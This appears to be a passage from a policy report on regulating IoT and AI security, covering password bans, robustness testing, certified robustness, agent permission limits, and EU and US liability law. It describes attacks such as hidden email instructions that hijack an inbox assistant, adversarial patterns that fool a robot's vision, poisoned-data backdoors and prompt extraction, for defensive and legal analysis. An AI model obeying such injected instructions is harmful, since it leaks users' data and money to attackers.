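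Van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues (2026), in *Am I Just Dumb?*, examined six bestselling devices bought in the Netherlands and found no shared default password on any of them. The only password set by a manufacturer was a printer's PIN, which was unique to that printer. British law does not apply to Dutch shops, although large brands often sell the same models in both countries. In 2021 DCMS estimated, from 253 investigations by the consumer group Which?, that about 10% of devices had default passwords. At that rate, a random sample of six devices would include none with a default password about half the time, so the Dutch result does not show that default passwords have become less common, let alone that the ban was responsible.

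More data may follow. OPSS's *Delivery Report 2025/26* describes more than 100 further product assessments but gives no compliance rate for them. The government must publish a full review of the regulations by April 2029, and the IoT Security Foundation's *PSTI Roundtable* invited businesses to discuss them with officials in August 2026 as part of an interim review. It would help if that review reported failures separately for each requirement.

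### Why the ban was possible

The ban had a big advantage because everyone already knew how to fix the problem. A random password of eight lower-case letters and digits has about 2.8 trillion possible values. Learning one camera's password doesn't help an attacker guess the next one, so the defence keeps working after attackers have studied it. *Best Practices for IoT Security* judged a similar rule in California fairly easy to implement and adequate against attacks that use default passwords.

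The fix is also cheap. Manufacturers told DSIT's researchers that the requirements were generally straightforward, apart from the one on update periods. They worried more about unsold stock, because the law also covers old products that are still on sale. DCMS estimated the cost of all three requirements at £212 million over ten years and the benefits at about £7 billion. The benefits figure depends on the assumption that the requirements would halve the number of cyber crime incidents, which DCMS had no direct measurement to support. If the benefits are proportional to the reduction in incidents, a reduction of only 1.5% would cover the costs.

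Shavell's objection to uniform rules hardly matters here because a unique password costs very little, even when it is wasted on a harmless light bulb.

Van Harten and colleagues found that people struggle to follow the government's advice to change their passwords. They asked 28 participants to try it on popular devices, which gave 84 attempts. In 50 of these, the participant found the password for an online account with the manufacturer rather than for the device itself, and in 49 of those 50 they believed they had followed the advice. Only one of the 84 attempts reached a password on the device. A ban on shared passwords makes the manufacturer responsible for the change, which it can make once for all users.

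### A pass mark for resisting attacks

A government that wanted an equally simple rule for AI might start by requiring a minimum test score. Developers would put a fixed set of questions to each system and could release it only if enough of its answers were acceptable. China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, uses pass rates on sets of test questions. A similar rule for attacks might require the inbox assistant to ignore the hidden instructions in 95% of test emails.

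Such a test would be cheap, and it would expose products with no defences at all. An average failure rate is also a sensible measure when the questions come from ordinary users, because it predicts how often they will get bad answers. But an attacker can keep sending emails until one works. If each email independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

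| Attacks resisted in the test | Chance of a success in 10 tries | In 50 tries | In 500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 5% | 39% |

Real attempts are not independent. If an assistant has ignored ten similar emails, it will probably ignore the eleventh, which makes the attack harder. But an email that works once may also work every time. Suppose one assistant fails at random on one email in 20, while another always obeys the same 50 emails in a test set of 1,000 and ignores the rest. Both score 95%. An attacker who discovers one of those 50 emails can use it on every customer of the second assistant, without any failed attempts that might reveal the attack.

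A higher pass mark would help, and a laboratory could check it. To be 95% confident that fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeds, it would need to run about 3,000 attacks and see them all fail, which is practical if software runs the tests. But the result would apply only to attacks like those in the test. Developers could train their systems on questions they knew would come up, so the laboratory would have to keep the questions secret and replace them often. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that published defences have often failed against attackers who adapt to them.

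It would be better to give skilled testers a fixed time and a fixed number of attempts, and count how many of their goals they achieve at least once. The "objective criteria" promised in prEN 18282 would be more useful if they worked this way. But the score would depend on the testers as well as the product, so an assistant might pass at one laboratory and fail at another. A manufacturer could fairly complain about this inconsistency if the law kept its product off the market.

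### Certified robustness

A model's answer is certifiably robust if there is a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input below a stated size can alter the answer. With this guarantee, there is no need to guess which attacks someone will try. A law could require image classifiers to have it for most of the pictures in a test.

Randomised smoothing is one of the more practical ways to get them, because it works with almost any classifier. The system makes many copies of a picture and adds random noise to each, shifting every brightness value slightly up or down. It runs the classifier on all the copies and gives the most common answer. If nearly all the copies get the same answer, a small deliberate change to the original cannot alter the majority.

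The size of the guarantee depends on two numbers. The first, *σ*, is the standard deviation of the noise, a measure of how strong it is. The second, *p*, is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer. When there are only two possible answers, such as "stop sign" and "not a stop sign", the guaranteed distance is

*R = σΦ⁻¹(p)*

Here *Φ⁻¹*, the inverse of the standard normal distribution's cumulative function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It gives zero for a probability of 0.5, so there is no guarantee when the copies are evenly split, and about 1.28 for 0.9. The formula is a special case of *R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))*, where *p₁* and *p₂* are the probabilities of the two most common answers. With only two answers, *p₂* is 1 − *p₁*, so *Φ⁻¹(p₂) = −Φ⁻¹(p₁)* and the formula reduces to *R = σΦ⁻¹(p₁)*.

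If *σ* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.9, then *R* is about 0.64. This is a distance on a scale where each brightness value runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every value. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, because each pixel has one each for red, green and blue. If an attacker spreads a distance of 0.64 evenly over all of them, each value changes by about 0.0017. Ordinary image files have 256 brightness levels, so this is less than half a level.

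An attacker can also concentrate the change in one place, as with the stickers on road signs. A sticker that turns a white patch of 20 by 20 pixels black changes the picture by a distance of about 35, more than 50 times the guaranteed 0.64, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

More noise gives a larger guarantee but also obscures the picture. Covering a change of eight brightness levels in every value, which most people would hardly notice, would require a *σ* of about 9.5 with *p* still at 0.9. The noise would be more than nine times as large as the whole range from black to white, so no classifier could recognise a stop sign through it.

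The guarantee is also statistical, because testers can only estimate *p*. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, a careful tester would use a lower figure for *p*, such as 0.88, to allow for chance. The guaranteed distance would then fall to about 0.59. Testing more copies would make this reduction smaller but take more computing.

### Whether a certificate makes a system secure

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security. They point out that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer, whether or not the current answer is right. If an attacker has already altered a picture of a stop sign so that the classifier labels it a speed limit sign, that wrong answer can also get a certificate. A classifier that labels every picture "speed limit" could get a certificate for each one.

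An attacker also doesn't have to make the kind of change that the certificate measures. Tilting or shifting a picture slightly can produce a large measured distance even though the picture looks almost the same. The usual certificates don't protect against backdoors or model theft. Someone who can see the certificates can use them to plan an attack, because they show where to look for a picture that would fool the model. Cullen and colleagues would therefore show the certificates only to people with trusted access.

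They worry most about how people will interpret the word "guarantee". A hospital that bought a certified scanner might decide it needed no other protection against altered images. Its staff would also have trouble judging what a distance of 0.64 meant for their own scans. Researchers usually report results on a few standard image collections, and those results may not carry over to other kinds of images.

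The best reply is that a partial guarantee is still worth having. Other defences respond to particular attacks, while a certificate rules out every attack below a certain size, including those nobody has invented yet, provided the classifier reads the original picture correctly. Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection can improve security, but they think the way people present certificates will probably lead users to neglect other precautions.

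Their point about wrong answers is weaker against a test before sale than against certificates issued while a system is in use. A laboratory knows what is in each test picture, so it can count only the pictures the classifier labels correctly and certifies to the required distance. The classifier that always answers "speed limit" would then fail the test. The regulator could also describe the published result as protection against small changes to images, without calling the product secure.

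But the distance would still be the wrong measure for many real attacks, including those on the inbox assistant. An instruction to forward invoices can be as long as the attacker likes, and adding the single word "not" to an email can reverse its meaning. Some researchers have begun to certify text classifiers against a limited number of edits, which might help with spam filters. A general requirement for certified robustness would make developers pay for extra computing, and often accept lower accuracy, to stop attacks that few criminals would bother to use. Governments would do better to fund the research for now, and perhaps later require certificates for narrow uses where small changes are the main danger.

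### Limits on what an agent may do

A mandate on the design of the whole system looks more promising than one on the model. To steal invoices through the inbox assistant, an attacker needs the assistant to read a hostile email, have access to the invoices and have a way to send them out. The law could require an agent that has read text from outside the organisation to get the user's approval before sending private data to a new address. The ETSI standard already requires developers to give a system only the permissions it needs, but developers decide what it needs. A mandate would take that decision away from them only where a system combines all three abilities.

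Like the password ban, this rule would be fairly easy to check. An inspector could replace the model with a simple program that always tries to follow hidden instructions, and see whether the surrounding software stops the message. The inspector would not have to find an email that fools the model. If the software passes, a cleverer email would not help the attacker, because the software does not depend on the model's judgement. The software could still contain mistakes, but programmers can usually correct those with an ordinary update.

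The law would have to define "outside text" carefully, because a colleague might forward a stranger's email, or the text might already be in the agent's memory, as in the attack Forcepoint described. The software would need to track where information came from even after the agent had summarised or stored it. Data can also leave through a shared document or a calendar invitation, so a rule covering only email would be easy to get around.

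Approval requests become useless if people see too many. Suppose an assistant sends 40 messages a day, two of them to new addresses. Requiring approval for every message would produce 40 requests a day, and most users would soon click "yes" without reading. Requiring approval only for new addresses would produce two. This narrower rule would miss an attacker who had taken over an existing contact's account, but it would probably stop more attacks than the broader one.

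Some attacks would get past any rule of this kind. For example, hidden text could make the assistant tell its user that a fraudulent invoice was genuine, and the user might then pay it. The rule would also hamper agents whose job is to deal with strangers, such as one that answers customers' questions from their account records. Their developers would need an alternative, such as software that gives each customer's conversation access only to that customer's records.

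Legislators could reduce the risk of locking a bad design into law by copying the structure of the British device rules. The act lets ministers set security requirements, and the regulations contain the details. Ministers have already amended those regulations to accept the Japanese and Singaporean labels and to exempt vehicles that other rules cover. They could revise a rule for agents in the same way when developers found a better safeguard. A sensible first version might apply only to agents that can move money or read large numbers of personal records, because an extra click is a small inconvenience compared with the harm those agents could do.

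## The EU's new product liability rules for insecure software

Product liability, unlike a technical mandate, leaves the design to the manufacturer but makes it pay when a defective product hurts someone. EU countries have applied such rules to physical goods for decades, and from 9 December 2026 EU law will extend them to software, including AI. People injured by an AI product will not have to prove that its maker was careless, and the maker will owe the same amount even if an attacker helped cause the injury. But the rules cover only certain kinds of harm, which do not include the theft of files or money.

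### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a directive from 1985. It imposes strict liability, under which a victim has to prove the damage, a defect in the product and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer did anything wrong. This is close to the liability in Shavell's model, where a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

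Software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it as part of a business. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for its defects.

Victims will often have several companies to sue, which makes it more likely that one of them can pay. If a robot injures someone because of a faulty vision model, the robot's maker and the model's supplier can each be liable for the full amount, as can the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU. Manufacturers cannot use contract terms to limit what they owe victims, and national laws cannot cap it. But the directive does not make anyone buy insurance, so a victim may get nothing if every liable company is insolvent. A small software firm can get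 a larger customer to agree not to pass on the cost of compensating victims for a defective component. This protects start-ups but gives them less reason to make the component safe.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December, so products placed on the market on the 9th are also covered. Older products stay under the old rules, although a substantial update can make an old product count as new.

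The directive does not apply directly, so each country has to pass its own law. An August survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve countries had drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October, according to Hausding's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reports that the law passed and applies from 9 December. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Victims in countries that miss the deadline must rely on the old national law until their parliaments act.

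### The provisions that matter for attacks

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take cybersecurity requirements into account where they affect safety, and according to the directive's preamble, a security vulnerability can make a product defective. The ETSI standard calls for developers to inform customers about threats they cannot resolve, but a warning does not cure a defect. A robot's maker could not escape liability just by stating in the manual that the robot may behave incorrectly if attacked.

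Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. They lose this defence if the product is still within their control and the defect comes from software or the lack of a necessary security update. Manufacturers keep control for as long as they can send updates. The directive does not require them to send any, but it makes them liable for harm caused by failing to send one that was needed for safety. In principle, this gives manufacturers a reason to sell devices they cannot update, but a vulnerability that existed at the time of sale would still count against them, and the Cyber Resilience Act should discourage such designs. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market.

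If a defect and an attacker both contributed to the harm, the manufacturer still owes the full amount. Courts can reduce the award if the victim was negligent, for example by ignoring an update that would have blocked the attack.

A victim with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the manufacturer disclose relevant evidence. The judge can also require the evidence to be easy to understand, if the judge thinks this is proportionate. Judges must limit disclosure to what is necessary and can protect trade secrets. The most useful documents would probably be reports from the manufacturer's own testers, especially if they had fooled the product in the same way. A cynical manufacturer might therefore test less, much as fines discouraged electric grid companies from looking for their own security problems. But avoiding tests is a poor strategy under strict liability, because the manufacturer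 pays for a defect whether or not it knew about it.

Proving a defect inside an AI system could still defeat most victims, so the directive includes several presumptions.

| What the victim shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer did not disclose evidence that it had to disclose | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
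| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | A causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The one for excessive difficulty should help most in AI cases. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of a complex technology, and victims need not explain which features of an AI system make their case hard to prove. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed an even lower threshold, which may conflict with the directive's aim of uniform rules. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) still predicts disputes about what counts as a defect in a complex system that adapts.

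### How a broken safety rule leads to liability

The presumption that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules links liability to compliance. For example, if the law requires robot makers to fix known security flaws and one maker doesn't, a person injured through such a flaw can prove the breach, and the maker then has to show that its robot was not defective. The maker risks paying damages as well as a fine. This is useful where inspectors are scarce, because injured people have their own reason to look for breaches.

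The cybersecurity duties in Article 15 of the AI Act could work this way once they start to apply, but a claimant would first have to show that the system's security was not "appropriate", which may be almost as hard as proving a defect. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that the list of attacks in Article 15 fits agents poorly, because it covers tampering at particular points and not using an agent to carry out a malicious plan over time. A household robot might also count as machinery, to which most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly. People harmed by the robot would then have to show a breach of machinery law or the Cyber Resilience Act.

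Ignoring a voluntary standard such as ETSI's does not trigger the presumption, but a court could still consider the standard when deciding what safety people are entitled to expect.

Complying with the rules helps a manufacturer's defence much less than a breach helps a victim's claim. Compliance is a complete defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect. A robot that passed every required assessment can still be defective, so its maker has a reason to fix weaknesses that the assessors missed. Firms that treated the payment card audit as the end of their security work had less reason to fix such weaknesses.

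### A robot that injures its owner

Suppose a household robot is carrying a pan of hot soup. A parcel in the hall is printed with a pattern that an attacker designed to confuse the robot's vision system. The robot fails to notice its owner, walks into her and burns her.

Her burns are a personal injury, which the directive covers. She can claim medical costs, lost income and, if her country's law allows it, compensation for pain. She would argue that the public is entitled to expect a robot not to walk into people because of a picture on a box. The maker could reply that no vision system resists every such picture. This may be true, but her claim concerns the whole robot. If a cheap contact sensor would have stopped the motors before the soup spilled, a court could easily find the robot defective without deciding how good its vision should have been.

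She could also argue that walking into someone is an obvious malfunction. The maker might reply that the circumstances were not ordinary because somebody had tampered with the parcel. But reasonably foreseeable use is enough, and she was using the robot for its normal purpose.

She may never find out that the parcel mattered, which under Shavell's analysis would be a reason to expect too few lawsuits. The directive reduces this problem because she does not have to identify the attacker or even know that there was one. If the cause is too hard to prove, she can try to show that a defect was likely.

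The old directive offered much less certainty. *Dissecting liabilities in adversarial surgical robot failures* (2020), a study of Danish and European law, found it unclear whether that directive covered adversarial attacks at all. The study also raised the possibility, which could still cause trouble, that compensation schemes might stop treating such failures as defects if they became common. A robot maker could likewise argue that people know all robots are easy to fool and so expect no better. The legal test depends on what the public is entitled to expect, so a weakness shared by the whole industry should not excuse its members. But the maker would have a better argument if the attacker had spent months in a laboratory with a copy of the robot. Nicolas expects that courts will have to decide which software errors justify compensation.

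### An assistant that leaks company files

Suppose a stranger sends an engineering firm an email with hidden instructions. The firm's AI assistant reads it and forwards a confidential bid to the stranger, who sells it to a competitor. The firm loses a contract worth €2 million.

The firm cannot recover this money under the directive, even if it proves that the assistant was defective. Only individual people ("natural persons") count as injured persons. The directive covers the destruction or corruption of data but treats leaks separately, and these files were leaked. It also excludes data used for professional purposes. The lost contract is a pure economic loss, a financial loss that does not result from injury or property damage, which does not by itself create liability.

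Small changes to the facts can change the result.

| Result of the attack | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A robot burns its owner | Yes, as a personal injury |
| A robot breaks its owner's television | Yes, as damage to private property |
| An assistant deletes someone's only copies of family photos | Yes, to the extent that this causes a financial loss |
| An assistant deletes a firm's customer database | No, because the firm used the data professionally |
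| An assistant leaks someone's private messages | No, because a privacy breach alone is not enough |
| An assistant tricks its user into paying a false invoice | No, because this is pure economic loss |

If the answer is yes, the victim still has to establish a defect and a causal link, with the help of the presumptions where they apply.

The engineering firm may have a claim under its contract with the supplier, but the contract may limit what the supplier owes. The directive's ban on such limits protects only people with claims under the directive. If the bid contained personal data, the people the data concerned could seek compensation under data protection law, possibly from the engineering firm itself.

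The preamble gives the risk of excessive litigation over professional data as a reason for the exclusions, and large businesses can negotiate contracts and buy insurance. A five-person firm that accepts a standard contract is in a weaker position, and a private user who pays a false invoice is weaker still. The directive therefore helps most with visible physical accidents, for which Schwarcz and Wolff thought liability already worked reasonably well, and does little about the hidden theft of information and money, which people already had the least incentive to sue over.

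### A known weakness with no complete fix

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the manufacturer controlled the product. Lawyers call this the development risk defence or the state-of-knowledge defence. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so it is not enough for a manufacturer to show that its own engineers had not read the research.

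This defence should usually fail for prompt injection and adversarial examples, because specialists have described both in detail. Companies also acknowledge the problem. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, quotes an annual report in which Meta lists prompt injection among the risks it faces. The defence depends on whether anyone could *discover* the defect, so the lack of a complete fix does not help the manufacturer.

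A manufacturer that knew about such attacks in general seems to have a weak argument that it could not have foreseen the particular pattern on the parcel. The robot's defect is that altered pictures can make it dangerous, and the pattern is only one way to exploit that defect. If each new pattern counted as a new and undiscoverable defect, the defence would cover almost every attack of this kind.

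Data poisoning is a harder case. Suppose an attacker hid a backdoor in the robot's vision model that no existing test could have found, though the manufacturer knew such backdoors were possible. A court that defined the defect as "vulnerability to poisoned data" would reject the defence, while one that defined it as "this backdoor" might accept it. The first definition is better for victims and gives manufacturers a reason to control where their data comes from. The second is closer to the wording of the defence, which refers to the particular defect that caused the damage.

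The answer will also depend on the country, because governments may abolish the defence in some circumstances or keep existing laws that exclude it. Covington (2025), a law firm's guide updated in August 2026, lists nine countries that had chosen to keep the defence, sometimes with exceptions, including Germany and the Netherlands. Finland's draft law excluded it, as existing Finnish law already did. A manufacturer could therefore win the backdoor case in Germany but lose it in Finland.

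The defence matters only once a product is defective. A manufacturer whose product has a known weakness will probably argue mainly that the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect, since nobody can build one that resists every attack. That argument is more persuasive for an assistant that drafts birthday messages than for a robot that carries boiling liquids, because expectations depend partly on what a product is for. A manufacturer that cannot make the model reliable can often limit what the product does.

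A hypothetical example shows what strict liability adds. A maker has 100,000 robots in use, and attacks on them cause one injury a year, costing €200,000. Contact sensors would cost €50,000 a year and prevent three-quarters of the injuries. If every victim claims and courts treat every such injury as the result of a defect, the sensors save the maker €150,000 a year in damages, so it would fit them even if no rule required it. It would still do so as long as more than a third of victims received compensation. The remaining injuries would cost it about €50,000 a year, or 50 cents a robot, which it could add to the price. Under a negligence rule, where a firm pays only if it was careless, a maker that had fitted the sensors might owe the remaining victims nothing.

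### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people who sued under national law because a developer or user of AI had been at fault. Cristina Frattone explains in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) that courts could have ordered defendants to disclose technical documents, even before a lawsuit began. If the victim proved the other elements of the claim, the court could have presumed the causal link.

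The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". It approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published the notice on 6 October, according to its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025).

Supporters of the withdrawal thought the proposal unnecessary or premature. Kroet (2025) reports in *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules* that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, wanted to implement the AI Act fully before adding more rules. She also said that a directive would not have produced uniform law, because each country would implement it differently. Svenja Hahn, a German member of the European Parliament, argued that product liability and existing national laws already gave consumers enough ways to claim. In IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*,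 the lawyer Peter Craddock accepted that national laws differ but said the differences do not usually change the outcome much.

Axel Voss, who was leading the Parliament's work on the proposal, told the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, that the Commission had given in to industry lobbying. He said the AI Act tries to prevent harm, whereas liability applies only after harm has occurred, so one cannot replace the other. Civil society groups argued in CDT's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025) that ordinary people can rarely prove what went wrong in an AI system. They also noted that the product liability rules do not cover discrimination or allow a claim against a bank or public body that merely uses someone else's AI. They wanted a new law that would not require proof of fault.

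Virkkunen's point about uniformity is fair, but it also counts against the new product liability law, which is a directive too and which the EU had adopted only a few months earlier. The slow and uneven work on national laws in 2026 shows the drawbacks of directives, but a regulation might be a better remedy because it applies directly in every country. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, recommended one for AI liability.

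The critics are right that the withdrawal left a gap. For example, if an attack made a bank's AI assistant leak a customer's account details and a thief emptied the account, the product liability rules would not cover the loss. The customer would have to rely on data protection law, banking rules or national liability law, without the help that the proposal offered.

That help would have been limited, because the customer would still have needed a national law that covered the loss and proof that somebody was at fault. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* criticises the proposal for leaving the meaning of fault to national law. This is a serious omission because even a careful developer cannot fully prevent prompt injection, so a court could have had every technical document and still not known whether the bank or the developer should have done more. Virkkunen's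 preference for implementing the AI Act first now means a longer wait than it did in 2025, because the last postponed high-risk duties start in August 2028.

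## Negligence, consumer protection and safe harbours in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's product liability directive, and state courts have not settled whether software counts as a product or a service. According to Ramakrishnan in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, negligence is the only kind of tort liability (compensation for harm outside a contract) that clearly applies to AI developers. The victim has to prove that the developer was careless, which is hard when even careful developers cannot stop every attack. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act without waiting for a victim to sue. Some states shield firms from lawsuits if they follow a recognised security framework.

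### What a claimant has to prove

A negligence claim has four parts. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it by being careless. The breach must have caused harm, and the harm must be of a kind that the law compensates.

*Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2018) discusses a consumer drone that injures someone after an adversarial example fools its vision system. The maker's duty is easy to establish, because people generally have to take reasonable care not to cause foreseeable physical injury. Breach is harder to establish, because the maker may have used the best vision system available, and even the best ones make mistakes. In 2018 there was also no accepted standard for protecting models from such attacks, so a court had nothing to compare the maker's work with. A court could now consult ETSI's standard or NIST's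 guidance, but both are worded so loosely that they would settle only the clearest cases.

American courts often judge carelessness by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. The firm in the earlier example refused to spend $100,000 a year on a defence that would have prevented $150,000 of expected harm, so a jury could find the refusal careless. But the claimant would have to prove those figures, and the best evidence is probably in the firm's own test results.

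Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, point out that courts look for a specific precaution the defendant should have taken and seldom ask whether it was reasonable to use an AI agent for the job. Claimants therefore do best when the defendant failed to take a basic precaution, and such failures seem to be common. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those had no access controls on their AI systems.

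A negligence claim can fail on causation even when the carelessness is obvious, because the claimant must normally show that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented the harm. The defence in the example stops three-quarters of attacks, so it easily meets this test. Suppose instead that a cheaper defence costs $50,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of the same $10 million attack from 2% to 1.2%. It is worth buying because it prevents $80,000 of expected harm a year, but it stops only 40% of attacks. A given victim would probably have suffered the same harm even with the defence in place, so a developer could leave it out with little fear of a lawsuit. The claimant would have to argue that the developer should have bought several such defences together.

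Good records can get around this problem. If the system's logs preserved the hostile email, an expert could resend it to a version with the defence and see how often it got through. Siva Kumar and colleagues urged developers to design their systems with such investigations in mind.

It may also be unclear whose carelessness led to the harm. The drone's maker might have taken a model published by academics, converted it to run on different software and hosted it on a commercial cloud service, and any of these steps could have introduced the weakness. The developer might blame the attacker, though courts can hold a defendant liable for failing to prevent a crime it should have foreseen. A 2025 California law stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

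The last requirement blocks many of the most likely claims. Like the EU directive, negligence law would rarely help a company whose hijacked assistant leaked a confidential bid, because it seldom imposes a duty to prevent purely financial loss. Federal courts also apply a rule called standing, which can exclude people whose data leaked but who have not yet lost anything.

Because of these obstacles, almost no lawsuit over poor security ends in a clear ruling on liability, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), the report of the Stanford and CSET workshop. Cases that settle or fail early set no precedent for later courts. The workshop's experts still did not call for a new liability law, because they thought it was too soon to know whether existing law needed major changes.

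### Treating a malfunction as evidence

Ramakrishnan proposes that courts fix part of the problem themselves with a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". A claimant who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without other evidence of carelessness. The jury could then find for the claimant but would not have to. Courts already allow a similar inference when, say, a barrel falls out of a warehouse window, because that rarely happens unless somebody was careless. A stronger version of the doctrine would make the developer prove that it had been careful.

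The doctrine would spare claimants the cost of hiring technical experts, who may be hard to find. Many independent specialists used to work for the leading AI companies and may still own shares in them, and testing organisations depend on those companies for access to their models.

Inferring fault from the failure itself suits some failures better than others. If a chatbot urges a user to commit suicide, most people would agree that the developer probably did something wrong. A successful prompt injection is weaker evidence, because attackers can also fool the models of careful developers. If every successful injection counted as a malfunction, juries could impose something close to strict liability. A court might avoid this by allowing the inference only when the attack was so crude that a competent developer would have stopped it.

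Ramakrishnan also wants developers to owe a duty of care over some financial and emotional harm. The duty would apply when a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, such as when an AI sales agent defrauds a customer. In a 2023 case that offers some precedent, New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for failing to supervise the employee responsible.

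But this duty may not help the victims of prompt injection. A clerk who is fooled by a convincing email into forwarding invoices is gullible, not dishonest, and a hijacked assistant is in much the same position. Ramakrishnan's alternative, a duty based on what people clearly expect a model not to do, fits better because people expect an assistant not to take orders from strangers.

Ramakrishnan also acknowledges that lawsuits have limits that no change in doctrine would remove. Liability discourages developers from investigating or disclosing problems, since their findings may help someone sue them. Ramakrishnan shares Shavell's concern about harm too large for a firm to pay for, and adds that liability may even make matters worse, because a company already facing ruinous damages has little more to lose and may take bigger risks to earn the money. Legislatures could add extra damages for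 developers that fail to look for harm or to hire independent auditors. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would be enough and concludes that the most advanced models need rules that apply before harm occurs. This is a change from 2024, when Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI.

### Suing the attacker

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims sue attackers and prosecutors charge them. Most of it depends on whether somebody accessed a computer without authorisation or damaged it. Logging in with a stolen password is clearly unauthorised access, but emailing hidden instructions to an AI inbox assistant may not be, because the address accepts mail from anybody. SC Media's *Hacking laws are a round hole for machine learning's square peg* quotes Kendra Albert of Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, who considers such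 attacks "much more like playing Go Fish" than hacking.

A prosecutor could argue instead that the attacker sent code that damaged the system. Siva Kumar and colleagues find this plausible if someone poisons a hospital's data so that patients get the wrong doses. They are less sure about a chatbot like Tay, whose purpose was to learn from its users.

Contract and trade secret law may fill some of the gaps, although terms of service bind only people who have agreed to them. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI assistant for doctors, sued a rival, Pathway Medical, for allegedly using prompt injection to extract the assistant's confidential instructions. The complaint also alleged that someone had used another person's medical credentials to gain access, so a court could find unauthorised access without deciding whether the prompts alone were enough. Most attackers are harder to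 identify than a business rival, and many could not pay damages.

### The FTC and "reasonable" security

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The agency has long treated poor data security as unfair, and two appeal court decisions show how far that power goes.

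The first case involved the hotel company Wyndham. Hackers broke into its computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole payment card data from more than 600,000 accounts. The FTC alleged basic failures, including missing firewalls and easily guessed passwords. Wyndham replied that the agency had no power over cybersecurity and had never told companies what it required. In 2015 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected both arguments. The court read the law as requiring a comparison of likely harm with the cost of better security, much as in negligence. It thought that, after the second and third break-ins, Wyndham could hardly claim not to have known that its security might fall short.

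LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, had more success against the FTC. An employee had installed file-sharing software that exposed a file on about 9,300 patients, and the FTC ordered the company to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. In 2018 the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit threw out the order. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that careless security could be unfair, but found the order too vague to enforce because it did not require LabMD to do or stop doing anything specific.

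Vague orders are a serious problem for the FTC because it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It must first obtain an order, and it can seek penalties only if the company breaks that order. Each of the two decisions binds courts only in its own region, but a company can challenge an FTC order in any region where it does business, so a national firm can choose the Eleventh Circuit.

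Under the Wyndham decision, the FTC could probably act against a company that gave an AI agent access to customers' accounts without basic precautions. Musser and colleagues find such a case easy to imagine, especially for weaknesses common to all machine learning models, which a company should anticipate. They still describe the agency's authority as uncertain. After LabMD, an order to "take reasonable steps against prompt injection" might be too vague to enforce. An order to get the customer's approval before an agent pays a new account should be specific enough. But the FTC would have to know which safeguard works before writing such an order, and it would in effect be imposing a technical mandate on one company.

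Deception is easier to prove. If a company advertises that nobody can hijack its assistant and somebody does, the FTC only has to compare the claim with the product. But companies can protect themselves by promising less.

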